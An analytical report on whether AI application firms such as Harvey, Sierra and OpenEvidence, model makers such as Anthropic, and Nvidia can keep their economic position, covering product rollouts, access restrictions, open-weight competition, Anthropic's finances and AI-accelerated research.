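Anthropic introduced 13 industry-specific tools between February 2025 and May 2026, or about one every five weeks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) cites The Information for that count. The first was Claude Code, and the newest were Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services. Anthropic used to warn customers before it launched a product that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does.

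Anthropic approached the design software companies Figma and Canva a few weeks before it launched Claude Design, and both expected to be partners, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic added features that made the tool a direct competitor. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board.

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company submits to American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it may compete with these start-ups "from time to time" in "select categories". This is stronger evidence than Expedia's warning about AI assistants, because Anthropic itself decides whether to compete. But a start-up can't learn much from the wording about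 which categories are safe.

A model maker may want applications to be cheap so that customers spend their money on the model. *Competitive Strategy in the Age of AI* (Tunguz, 2026) argues that this is Anthropic's strategy, and compares it with Google, which gave away a browser and an operating system to protect its search business. An application firm can't easily compete with a supplier that is willing to earn nothing from the application.

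The pricing of Claude for Legal fits that account. Anthropic launched it on 12 May 2026 with 12 plug-ins for different areas of law and 20 connectors to other software, as Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026) describes, and included it in existing Claude plans. Activant Capital's *Legal Tech* (2026) interprets the low price differently, arguing that the model makers are selling distribution and integration and leaving the best-paid legal work to specialists. Which reading is right depends on whether lawyers find the cheap version good enough. Typesetters also thought they had kept the high-quality work, until designers accepted lower quality.

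One of the 20 connectors links Claude to Harvey, the best-known legal AI start-up, so Anthropic treats Harvey as a partner as well as a competitor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's first legal plug-ins set off a fall in software shares, and a few weeks later it announced partnerships with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026). A partnership like this brings Harvey more users, but it could also turn Harvey into a supplier that lawyers reach through Claude, much as Uber's customers now book Expedia's hotels without visiting Expedia.

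In *No, Anthropic isn’t going to replace all other tech companies*, Jensen, whose own business runs on Claude, takes seriously the argument that a model maker could absorb applications in general, but thinks it is wrong. According to the argument, business software records the steps of a job in code, and AI products now record them in written instructions and plug-ins. If one company supplies the model, the format for those instructions and the marketplace where people find them, an application firm would have very little left to sell.

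### Losing access to the model

An AI application firm can quickly lose access to a supplier's models, as happened in 2025 to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool similar to Cursor. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In May, Anthropic released its Claude 4 models without giving Windsurf direct access to them. In early June, with less than five days' notice, it also cut off most of Windsurf's capacity for the older Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a TechCrunch audience that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power.

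Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers and offered its users a discount on Google's Gemini. The sale to OpenAI collapsed in July. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored access soon afterwards. Anthropic had restricted access more because of the expected buyer than because of Windsurf's product, so few application firms are likely to face the same treatment. But any firm considering a sale to one model maker now has to consider how the others might respond before the sale closes.

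A restriction in June 2026 affected more customers. Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, gave weaker results when customers used it to build their own AI software or hardware. The official purpose was to stop foreign adversaries and competing laboratories from improving their technology with the model. After complaints, Anthropic agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. The Decoder reports that developers told The Information they feared similar limits on ordinary features of AI products.

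In August The Information asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI would go on selling their best models at all. 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* (roughly, "Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling businesses their most advanced AI?"), summarises three reasons they might not:

- The models could help criminals, and the US government has pressed both companies to release some of them in stages, with each early customer needing approval.
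- Competitors can train cheaper models on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. A former Anthropic researcher said that preventing it completely is basically impossible.
- The model makers could earn more by keeping the best model for their own applications.

The first two reasons can serve the third because, as 龙 notes, the companies don't have to weaken a model when they use it in their own products. An outsider would find it hard to tell a safety measure from a commercial one.

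Both companies still have strong reasons to keep selling. API sales bring in billions of dollars, and a market leader that withheld its model from competitors would invite an antitrust investigation.

Most customers are more likely to face smaller disruptions. Anthropic has changed its usage limits and can retire a model that a customer's product depends on, according to AI Founders' *Anthropic míří na burzu* (roughly, "Anthropic heads for the stock market", 2026), an analysis of the amended share-offering document from a customer's point of view. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the restrictions ended. An application firm that could send its requests to another company's model would have kept working.

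### Customers who build their own

AI coding tools also make it cheaper for customers to write the software themselves. The make-or-buy formula for typesetting also applies here. Suppose a legal tool costs $1,200 a year per lawyer, and a law firm could rent the model behind it for $400 a year per lawyer. If building and maintaining its own version cost $400,000 a year in staff, a firm with more than 500 lawyers would save money by building one. If AI cut the staff cost to $100,000, the threshold would fall to 125 lawyers.

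Those figures are invented, but Activant Capital notes that large American law firms are building more of their own tools. Harvey's customers pay an average of about $133,000 a year, close to the median wage of one American software developer, so a typical customer would save little by hiring a developer to replace Harvey. The largest customers pay far more than the average, so they have the most reason to replace it.

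The calculation leaves out some costs of home-made software. The customer has to test it with every new model, keep clients' documents secure and fix it urgently if it fails before a deadline. A customer may also build a good first version and then lose the only employee who understands it. These costs protect application firms, but AI may lower some of them too.

### Harvey, Sierra and OpenEvidence

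Three of the most successful AI application firms are Harvey, which sells to lawyers, Sierra, which sells to customer-service departments, and OpenEvidence, which sells to doctors. The revenue, customer and valuation figures for Harvey come from Ambrogi (2026), *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. Those for Sierra and OpenEvidence come from company announcements and press reports, and are about a year old.

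| | Harvey | Sierra | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Legal research, drafting and document review | Agents that handle customer-service enquiries | Answers to doctors' clinical questions |
| Who pays | Law firms and company legal departments | Companies, often for each problem solved | Advertisers, largely drug companies |
| Run-rate revenue | Over $400 million (September 2026) | $100 million (November 2025) | Over $100 million (January 2026) |
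| Customers or users | More than 3,000 customers | Hundreds of companies | Over 40% of American doctors daily, by its own count |
| Valuation | $15.5 billion (September 2026) | $10 billion (September 2025) | $12 billion (January 2026) |
| Models | Several makers' models; has begun training its own | Several makers' models | Includes its own specialised medical models |

Harvey's run rate roughly quadrupled in 13 months, from about $100 million in August 2025. Harvey has also bought Guardrails AI, whose software checks the output of AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*). Investors valued Harvey at about 39 times its run rate, which makes sense only if they expect it to keep growing for years.

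Harvey sells the work of fitting models to a law firm, such as connecting them to the firm's documents and stopping a lawyer on one case from seeing confidential files from another. The model can't set Harvey apart, because by September 2025 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also used Claude in their legal assistants, according to *Anthropic’s $13bn Raise Signals Shifting Ground for Legal AI*.

How a law firm bills affects how much it will pay for legal AI. A firm that charges by the hour earns less when a task takes less time, while a firm that charges a flat fee keeps the saving. Contrary Research cites a 2025 report in which 71 per cent of clients preferred flat fees. Wider use of flat fees would increase demand for legal AI, but Claude for Legal would benefit as much as Harvey.

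Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Clay Bavor, formerly of Google, founded Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents. Sierra usually charges its clients only when an agent solves a customer's problem without passing the customer to a human. It therefore pays for failed attempts but keeps the savings when models get cheaper, at least until a competitor lowers its price. Its agents look up orders and accounts in systems that belong to its clients or to older software companies such as Salesforce. Those companies hold the customer records that supposedly make an application hard to replace.

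OpenEvidence is free to doctors, so a model maker can't win them over by charging less. It also licenses articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals, which makes its answers easier to check. But advertisers will pay only while doctors keep using it. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched healthcare products in January 2026, and a medical publisher could license its articles to them too.

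Much of the argument that such firms will last comes from people who invest in them. Activant Capital and GV are investment firms, and a venture capital firm runs Contrary Research. Rogers, a founder and investor in young companies, argues in *I worked with Steve Jobs at Apple* (2026) that model makers can't redesign the daily work of every hospital, insurer and law firm, so a start-up that does this for its customers becomes painful to remove. OpenAI has set up a subsidiary, DeployCo, to do much the same work, which suggests that it doesn't accept this limit.

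Some of the gloomier forecasts also come from investors. Tunguz is a venture capitalist, as is Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who predicted in April 2026 that soon only the model makers would have the most powerful models. Casado's firm has invested in Cursor and Harvey, which would suffer if he is right but benefit if such warnings discourage the model makers from restricting access.

Rogers's best historical evidence is about companies that survived competition from Apple. Dropbox kept going after Apple and Google added file storage to their own systems, and Spotify survived Apple Music. Both work on devices from many manufacturers. Similarly, an AI application firm can offer models from several makers, which Anthropic has little reason to do. Offering several models is most valuable while different models are best at different jobs. If one maker moved far ahead, every application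 firm would need that maker's model. If all the models became equally good, customers wouldn't care about the choice.

### Applying the survival conditions

From the comparison of past intermediaries, several things seem to have helped them survive a new technology. The table applies these to three kinds of AI product, whose makers may be less successful than Cursor or Harvey.

| Condition | Coding tool | Legal assistant | General writing tool | Prediction |
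|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asset that better models don't make cheap | Partly: records of how programmers correct its code | Partly: connections to a law firm's files and access rules | No | Writing tools lose customers first |
| Legal responsibility for the result | No | No: the lawyer is responsible | No | No protection for any of them |
| Two sides that each come for the other | No | Possibly, if law firms and their clients share work in it | No | Legal tools last longer if clients join |
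| Control of supply | Only with a good model of its own | No: publishers own the main legal databases | No | Coding firms with their own models outlast the others |
| Income the new technology doesn't reduce | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Little protection unless a larger company owns the tool |

Legal responsibility helped protect ADP, but it protects AI application firms less because their customers often remain responsible for the AI's errors. A lawyer who uses AI is still responsible for the result. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Companies that use AI for customer service can also be held responsible. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares for bereaved travellers, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. Sierra or Harvey could become harder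 to displace by accepting this kind of liability, but a single bad error might cost them more than the customer pays in a year.

Control of legal sources doesn't help Harvey much either. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the main legal databases, and Claude for Legal connects to it directly. Claude also connects to iManage and NetDocuments, where many law firms store their files. A law firm could therefore replace Harvey without moving its documents. The companies that hold the documents and databases are in a stronger position than Harvey, which searches them.

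Regulation gives an AI legal assistant some extra time before customers replace it. A law firm may spend months checking that a new supplier keeps client information confidential, and it won't want to repeat those checks for a small saving. This advantage is smaller if the firm has already approved Claude for other work.

Every condition leads to the prediction that a general writing tool will not last, and Jasper's troubles are consistent with that. A coding tool has a better chance if it can afford its own model, which is why Cursor needed so much computing power. The prediction is less clear for a legal assistant, which could keep its customers for a long time but still have to lower its prices each year as the alternatives improve. Premise 3 is therefore strong for products that mainly make a model easier to use, and weaker for those that do a lot of work inside a customer's organisation.

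### Where the historical comparison breaks down

Linotype supplied some of the equipment for desktop publishing, but it didn't generally compete with typesetting shops for advertising agencies' orders. An AI model maker develops the next technology and can also sell finished products in competition with its customers. It knows which customers' usage is growing fastest, even when their contracts stop it from training on their data.

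Upsetting a large customer would also hurt the model maker more than upsetting a single typesetting shop would have hurt Linotype. AI Founders reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Most of its customers pay by usage and can move their work elsewhere. Small application firms have less influence because losing one would hardly affect Anthropic's income.

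Antitrust law could restrain a model maker that treats its customers unfairly, but a case can take longer than a start-up with a year's cash can wait. The Decoder compares the AI companies with Microsoft and Google, both of which courts found to be illegal monopolists. The US government sued Microsoft in 1998, and an appeals court upheld the main finding only in 2001. Netscape, the browser maker at the centre of the case, had agreed to sell itself to America Online in November 1998.

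AI is also changing faster than typesetting did. About 35 years passed between the first phototypesetters and desktop publishing. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from model versions it had released in the previous six months. Application firms can cope with this pace more easily than typesetters could have. A shop that had just bought a phototypesetter still had to pay for it when something better arrived, while an AI application firm can rent the new model without having bought the old one. Its competitors can do the same on the same day, so moving early gives it little advantage. But the firm can lose its investment in software it wrote to make up for the old model's weaknesses.

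Revenue can also lag behind a fall in demand, because a customer with a one-year contract may keep paying for months after it stops needing the product. Harvey announced its $400 million run rate less than four months after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, too soon for many customers to have come up for renewal with both products available. Renewal rates and prices in 2027 will be better evidence than this year's growth.

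Investors' money can keep a firm going even longer. Harvey has raised more than $1.5 billion since 2022, so it could remain independent for several years even if its business weakened. About half of new American businesses close within five years anyway, so if half of today's AI application firms disappeared by 2031, that wouldn't support premise 4. A fair comparison would use software firms that raised similar amounts ten years earlier, and count firms that sold themselves at a profit, as Cursor did, separately from those that ran out of customers.

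## Whether the model makers could be displaced in turn

A law firm that cancels Harvey and uses Claude directly still pays a model maker, so model makers could gain when application firms fail. But model makers spend much of their revenue on computing power, and customers pay them because a trained model makes that power useful. A customer who could get an equally good model for free would have to pay only for the computing power.

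### Are model makers intermediaries?

Of the historical cases, the computer bureaus most resemble the model makers. A model maker rents out a trained model much as a bureau rented out a computer that its customers couldn't afford. It is a replacing intermediary in that its model does work that programmers, translators and lawyers used to do, and it keeps the difference between its prices and its computing costs.

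Payroll bureaus bought their computers from manufacturers, while Anthropic and OpenAI develop their own models, which makes them partly manufacturers, like Linotype. But models become outdated much faster than typefaces. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from versions less than six months old. The only lasting protection a model maker may have is its ability to keep producing better models.

To apply the test that ADP passed, suppose customers had a free model as good as the best on sale. They would still need computers to run it on, security for their data and someone to call when it failed. A cloud company can sell them all of that.

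### Models that anyone can download

American companies already use free models for a lot of work. In a report on an investigation by two US House committees, the Republican chairs found that companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best closed ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, which built its own model on the Chinese model Kimi, gave the investigation documents and briefings.

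Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so when Airbnb uses Qwen instead of renting an American model, the American company loses a sale and the money stays with Airbnb rather than going to Alibaba.

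The Chinese models are close behind the American ones. In September 2026, according to the chairs, an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

Two things could weaken this competition. The chairs say much of the Chinese progress came from using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, so better defences might slow it. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company can usually keep running a model it has already downloaded, so stricter licences would mostly affect future models.

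The chairs' 12 recommendations include a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and a national effort to build American open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The ban would help Anthropic and OpenAI, but the American open-weight models would compete with them.

Amazon released such an alternative, Ergo, eleven days after the report. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that were excluded from the training data. Ergo completed 65.4 per cent of them at the first attempt, compared with 85.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and did so at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). It beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3 per cent) and Opus 4.8 (40.8 per cent).

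Whether Ergo is really cheaper depends on what a failure costs. Amazon puts Ergo's average cost at $1.41 a task, so Opus would cost about $14.10. If each failure takes *x* dollars of a programmer's time to put right, the two models cost the same when

1.41 + 0.346*x* = 14.10 + 0.147*x*

which makes *x* about $64, or roughly an hour's pay for a typical American software developer. Opus is the better buy when failures take longer than that to fix. Ergo is better when a failure does little harm, or when a program can detect it and try again.

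The gap was much wider on very long tasks. Ergo completed 20.5 per cent of them, while Opus 5.5 completed 60.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 72.6 per cent. But Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus on DeepSWE, a public coding test. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so Amazon's hidden tasks are probably a better guide, even though Amazon chose them. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo ranked only 32nd among all models on one index of agent tasks.

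A software developer's small comparison shows how easily a customer can try a cheaper model. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran the same podcast-summarising program once with Ergo and once with Opus, both through Amazon's cloud service. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and found 20 verified links, while Opus cost $1.04 and found 32. Bien thought Opus followed instructions more closely and was worth the extra money for this job.

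Amazon can afford to give Ergo away because it rents out the computers that run it. A cloud company gains when models are cheap, just as a model maker gains when applications are cheap.

### Better algorithms help followers too

Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but outsiders seem to have overestimated how much computing it takes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

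Part of the evidence comes from comparing two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how well it does so. Reinforcement learning then trains it on tasks such as writing code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Most of that improvement must therefore have come after pretraining.

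Better algorithms let a company with fewer chips reach the same level later. If a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln *k* / ln *g*

years, provided it learns the same methods. With a tenth of the computing power and an invented fivefold improvement each year, that takes about 17 months. The leader will have moved on by then, but customers who were satisfied with its old model can buy the follower's.

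Some of the methods are public. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public recipes and data from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A newcomer can have all of these gains for free. But their largest training run used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for big models.

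Other methods work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A trailing firm with few chips would gain little from copying it.

Kaplan's disclosure is also limited evidence that training is cheap. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest, such as Fable, to have used more computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, in a statement covered by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*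 (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). If so, Anthropic has some knowledge that its rivals can't yet match.

### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026). Percentage growth naturally falls as a company gets bigger, but the increase in dollars shrank too. Quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, based on the half-year total of $16.3 billion quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai 2026).

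Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower growth on a period when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's were impressive, and expects growth to pick up again. Even if this explanation is right, it suggests that customers can move a lot of spending within a few months. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, only 3.5 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Cheaper competitors may have put pressure on Anthropic's prices, but those prices haven't collapsed.

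Anthropic's costs rose faster than its revenue in the third quarter, and it had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blames the roughly $5 billion cost of computing power rented on short contracts. Excluding share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, it still made a profit, but its margin fell from 19 per cent to 15 per cent.

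Anthropic has signed longer contracts to get cheaper computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments outside that total. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, so it isn't close to running out of money. But the contracts make sense only if its revenue keeps growing fast.

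Long contracts also make a fall in prices more dangerous. Suppose a model maker sells $100 billion of services a year and must pay $60 billion for computing. If competition cuts its prices by 30 per cent and it sells the same amount of work, the money left after computing costs falls from $40 billion to $10 billion. In this respect Anthropic is like a typesetting shop that had just bought a phototypesetter, but Anthropic's data centres can also run the next model.

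Some of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), while Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion. Amazon rents computers to Anthropic, owns part of it, and offers Ergo alongside Claude, which it resells. Google and SpaceX also supply Anthropic and train competing models. Using several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, since none would want to lose such a large customer to the others.

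### Is Nvidia any safer?

Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, so it earns money whichever of them wins. Its revenue in the latest quarter was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and its net profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That quarterly profit is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so Nvidia currently earns much more of the industry's profit than Anthropic does.

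A profit that large gives customers a reason to do without Nvidia. To apply the make-or-buy formula with invented figures, suppose a cloud company pays Nvidia $40,000 for a chip and could have its own made for $15,000, plus $1 billion a year for design. Making its own saves money once it needs more than 40,000 chips a year. Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips, and Anthropic has ordered five gigawatts of capacity based on Google's.

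Software has protected Nvidia from this. Programmers have written AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, since 2007, and moving that code to another company's chips takes skilled work. AI coding tools make that work cheaper, so Nvidia's chips may be helping to weaken one of its advantages. Nvidia also depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture most of its AI chips, so it too is in the middle of the supply chain.

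Being a supplier didn't save Kodak when photofinishers lost their customers, but people will need chips of some kind for as long as they use AI. Nvidia's investors could still do badly. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its shares then fell by more than 80 per cent, although it remained the leading maker of routers and internet traffic kept growing. Nvidia looks safer than any single model maker, but it depends on the same boom. If Anthropic and similar companies couldn't pay for the data centres they have ordered, chip sales would fall.

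### Customers and scale

Even if their models are only slightly better than free ones, model makers share some of Harvey's protection, because large customers find switching troublesome. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. It adds that open-weight models don't come with the support and integration that keep the biggest customers.

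The evidence on whether model makers could be displaced is mixed. Switching can be slow. DoorDash thinks it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. But that delay also protects the free Chinese model once it is in place. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), so OpenAI's head start had not secured its lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warns that Anthropic's lead could be just as brief. The analyst Harrison Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, says Anthropic still has to integrate deeply with its customers.

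Scale helps model makers more clearly. A model maker with many customers can spread the cost of training over them, and it can use methods that are only worthwhile in large training runs. These are advantages over small newcomers, but not over Google or Amazon.

### When a company's own AI produces the next technology

Typesetting shops could only wait for somebody else's machines. A model maker might be able to use its current AI to develop whatever comes next, and so replace its own products before an outsider can. The argument that this would end the historical pattern has four premises, lettered here to keep them apart from the report's five:

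- A. Displaced intermediaries usually lost to a technology that an outsider had developed.
- B. AI now speeds up the development of better AI.
- C. The company with the best AI gets most of this speed-up, and others can't quickly copy the results.
- D. Customers will pay enough extra for the best AI to keep that company profitable.

If all four are true, a leading model maker should keep its position. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-offering document to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

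The earlier cases support Premise A well. Apple, Adobe and Aldus made desktop publishing possible, and OpenAI made the chatbot that students used instead of Chegg. But inventing the next technology doesn't guarantee a profit from it. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto built a personal computer with windows and a mouse in 1973, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from such computers. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A model maker has an easier task than Xerox had, because it sells its next model to the same customers through the same API.

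The best evidence for premise B is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had unusual access to the company. It found that Anthropic's capabilities had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. It also found that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Outsiders can't check that explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

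Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help the researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but not on that assessment. A model's capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace without extra computing means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. That in turn takes both research work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computers grows as before, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the amount of research work:

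speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in research work)

Finding algorithms two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much research work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. Both figures depend on the equal weighting, which is an assumption. Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

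The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from this training a year later than OpenAI. On that account, AI's help with research explains much less of the change.

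Premise C is the weakest of the four. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic matched OpenAI's biggest recent advance in about a year and then overtook OpenAI. OpenAI may also be speeding up again. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, although its models' capabilities haven't sped up to match. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information could accelerate other developers, which suggests that competitors could use its methods if they learned them.

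Followers can also use AI for research. They can rent a leading model, unless its maker forbids it, or run an open-weight one. Kaplan's post is a reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pause at agreed limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Such a pause would give any company or country outside the agreement time to catch up.

But a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. If it stays five months behind while everyone's progress doubles in speed, the gap in ability grows to what used to be ten months of progress. If only the leader speeds up, the gap keeps growing. The delay is therefore worth tracking, starting from the five months that Zhipu took to match Mythos Preview in one area of cybersecurity. If the delay gets longer while progress speeds up, premise C will look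 much stronger.

Whether premise D holds depends on the kind of work. Airbnb doesn't need the best model to summarise a support call, and free models can do more jobs each year. Many companies may settle for a model that is good enough, as designers did. In Amazon's own tests, though, the best closed models were worth far more than Ergo on long and difficult projects. A leading model maker could remain profitable by selling models only for that work, but it would have to keep finding harder problems that customers will pay to solve.

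Even if all four premises hold, they protect only the leading company. The lead has already passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, so model makers as a group could keep their place between chipmakers and customers while individual companies lose theirs. AI research could also find a much cheaper way to train a model. The company that found it would gain at first, but if the method leaked, many others could afford to become model makers.

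## Who is forecast to hold economic power from AI

A company can lose its lead while its owners stay rich. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI among business customers in April 2026, OpenAI's shareholders kept their shares. Premise 5, that forecasts giving lasting economic power to today's winners should carry less weight, could therefore be right about firms but wrong about their owners. Rich owners also don't always have much say in how a country is run.

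### Position, wealth and influence

*Economic power* is control over income, assets or access that other people need. It takes several forms, which can last for very different lengths of time:

- A firm's *market position* lasts as long as customers or suppliers have to deal with it.
- Its *owners' wealth* lasts as long as they hold something valuable, which need not be shares in that firm.
- *Political influence* gained with that wealth lasts as long as officials and voters respond to it, or as long as the laws it produced still work.

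Kodak's position in photography lasted about a century. Its founder, George Eastman, gave away roughly $100 million before he died in 1932, much of it to the University of Rochester and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both universities were still wealthy when Kodak went bankrupt.

Companies can also turn wealth into influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) mentions the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes. But political protection can fail suddenly. New York's 1937 limit on taxi numbers was still in force when Uber arrived, but it no longer kept competitors out.

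### If consumers gain most

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of their innovations to society. If AI follows that pattern, its users will get nearly all the benefit.

Nordhaus used figures for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than adding up the value of individual inventions. When higher productivity lowers costs, firms keep as extra profit whatever they don't pass on to customers through lower prices. He estimated that firms at first kept about 7 per cent of the gain, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year.

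A simplified calculation shows how those figures combine. Suppose an innovation produces the same benefit every year, the innovator starts by keeping a share *a* of it, and that share shrinks at a rate *d*. If people discount future benefits at a rate *r*, the innovator's share of the total value is

*a* × *r* / (*r* + *d*)

With *a* at 7 per cent, *d* at 20 per cent and *r* at 9 per cent, the innovator's share is 2.2 per cent. If the extra profit shrank by 5 per cent a year instead, the share would still be only 4.5 per cent. Displacement therefore explains only part of the low share, because innovators kept little even at the start.

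The estimate is an average over half a century of innovation, so it doesn't show what the most successful company keeps. It also ends in 2001, before Google and Facebook showed how profitable a dominant online service could be. And it measures extra profit, so it leaves out the pay of engineers and managers.

AI's suppliers already seem to be keeping a larger share of the benefits than Nordhaus's average innovator, who kept 2.2 per cent. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia makes a profit of about $261 billion a year. For that profit alone to be 2.2 per cent of AI's benefits, those benefits would have to be worth nearly $12 trillion a year, or about a tenth of the world economy. But Nvidia's customers are buying chips for work they expect to do later, so its profit could fall long before the benefits do.

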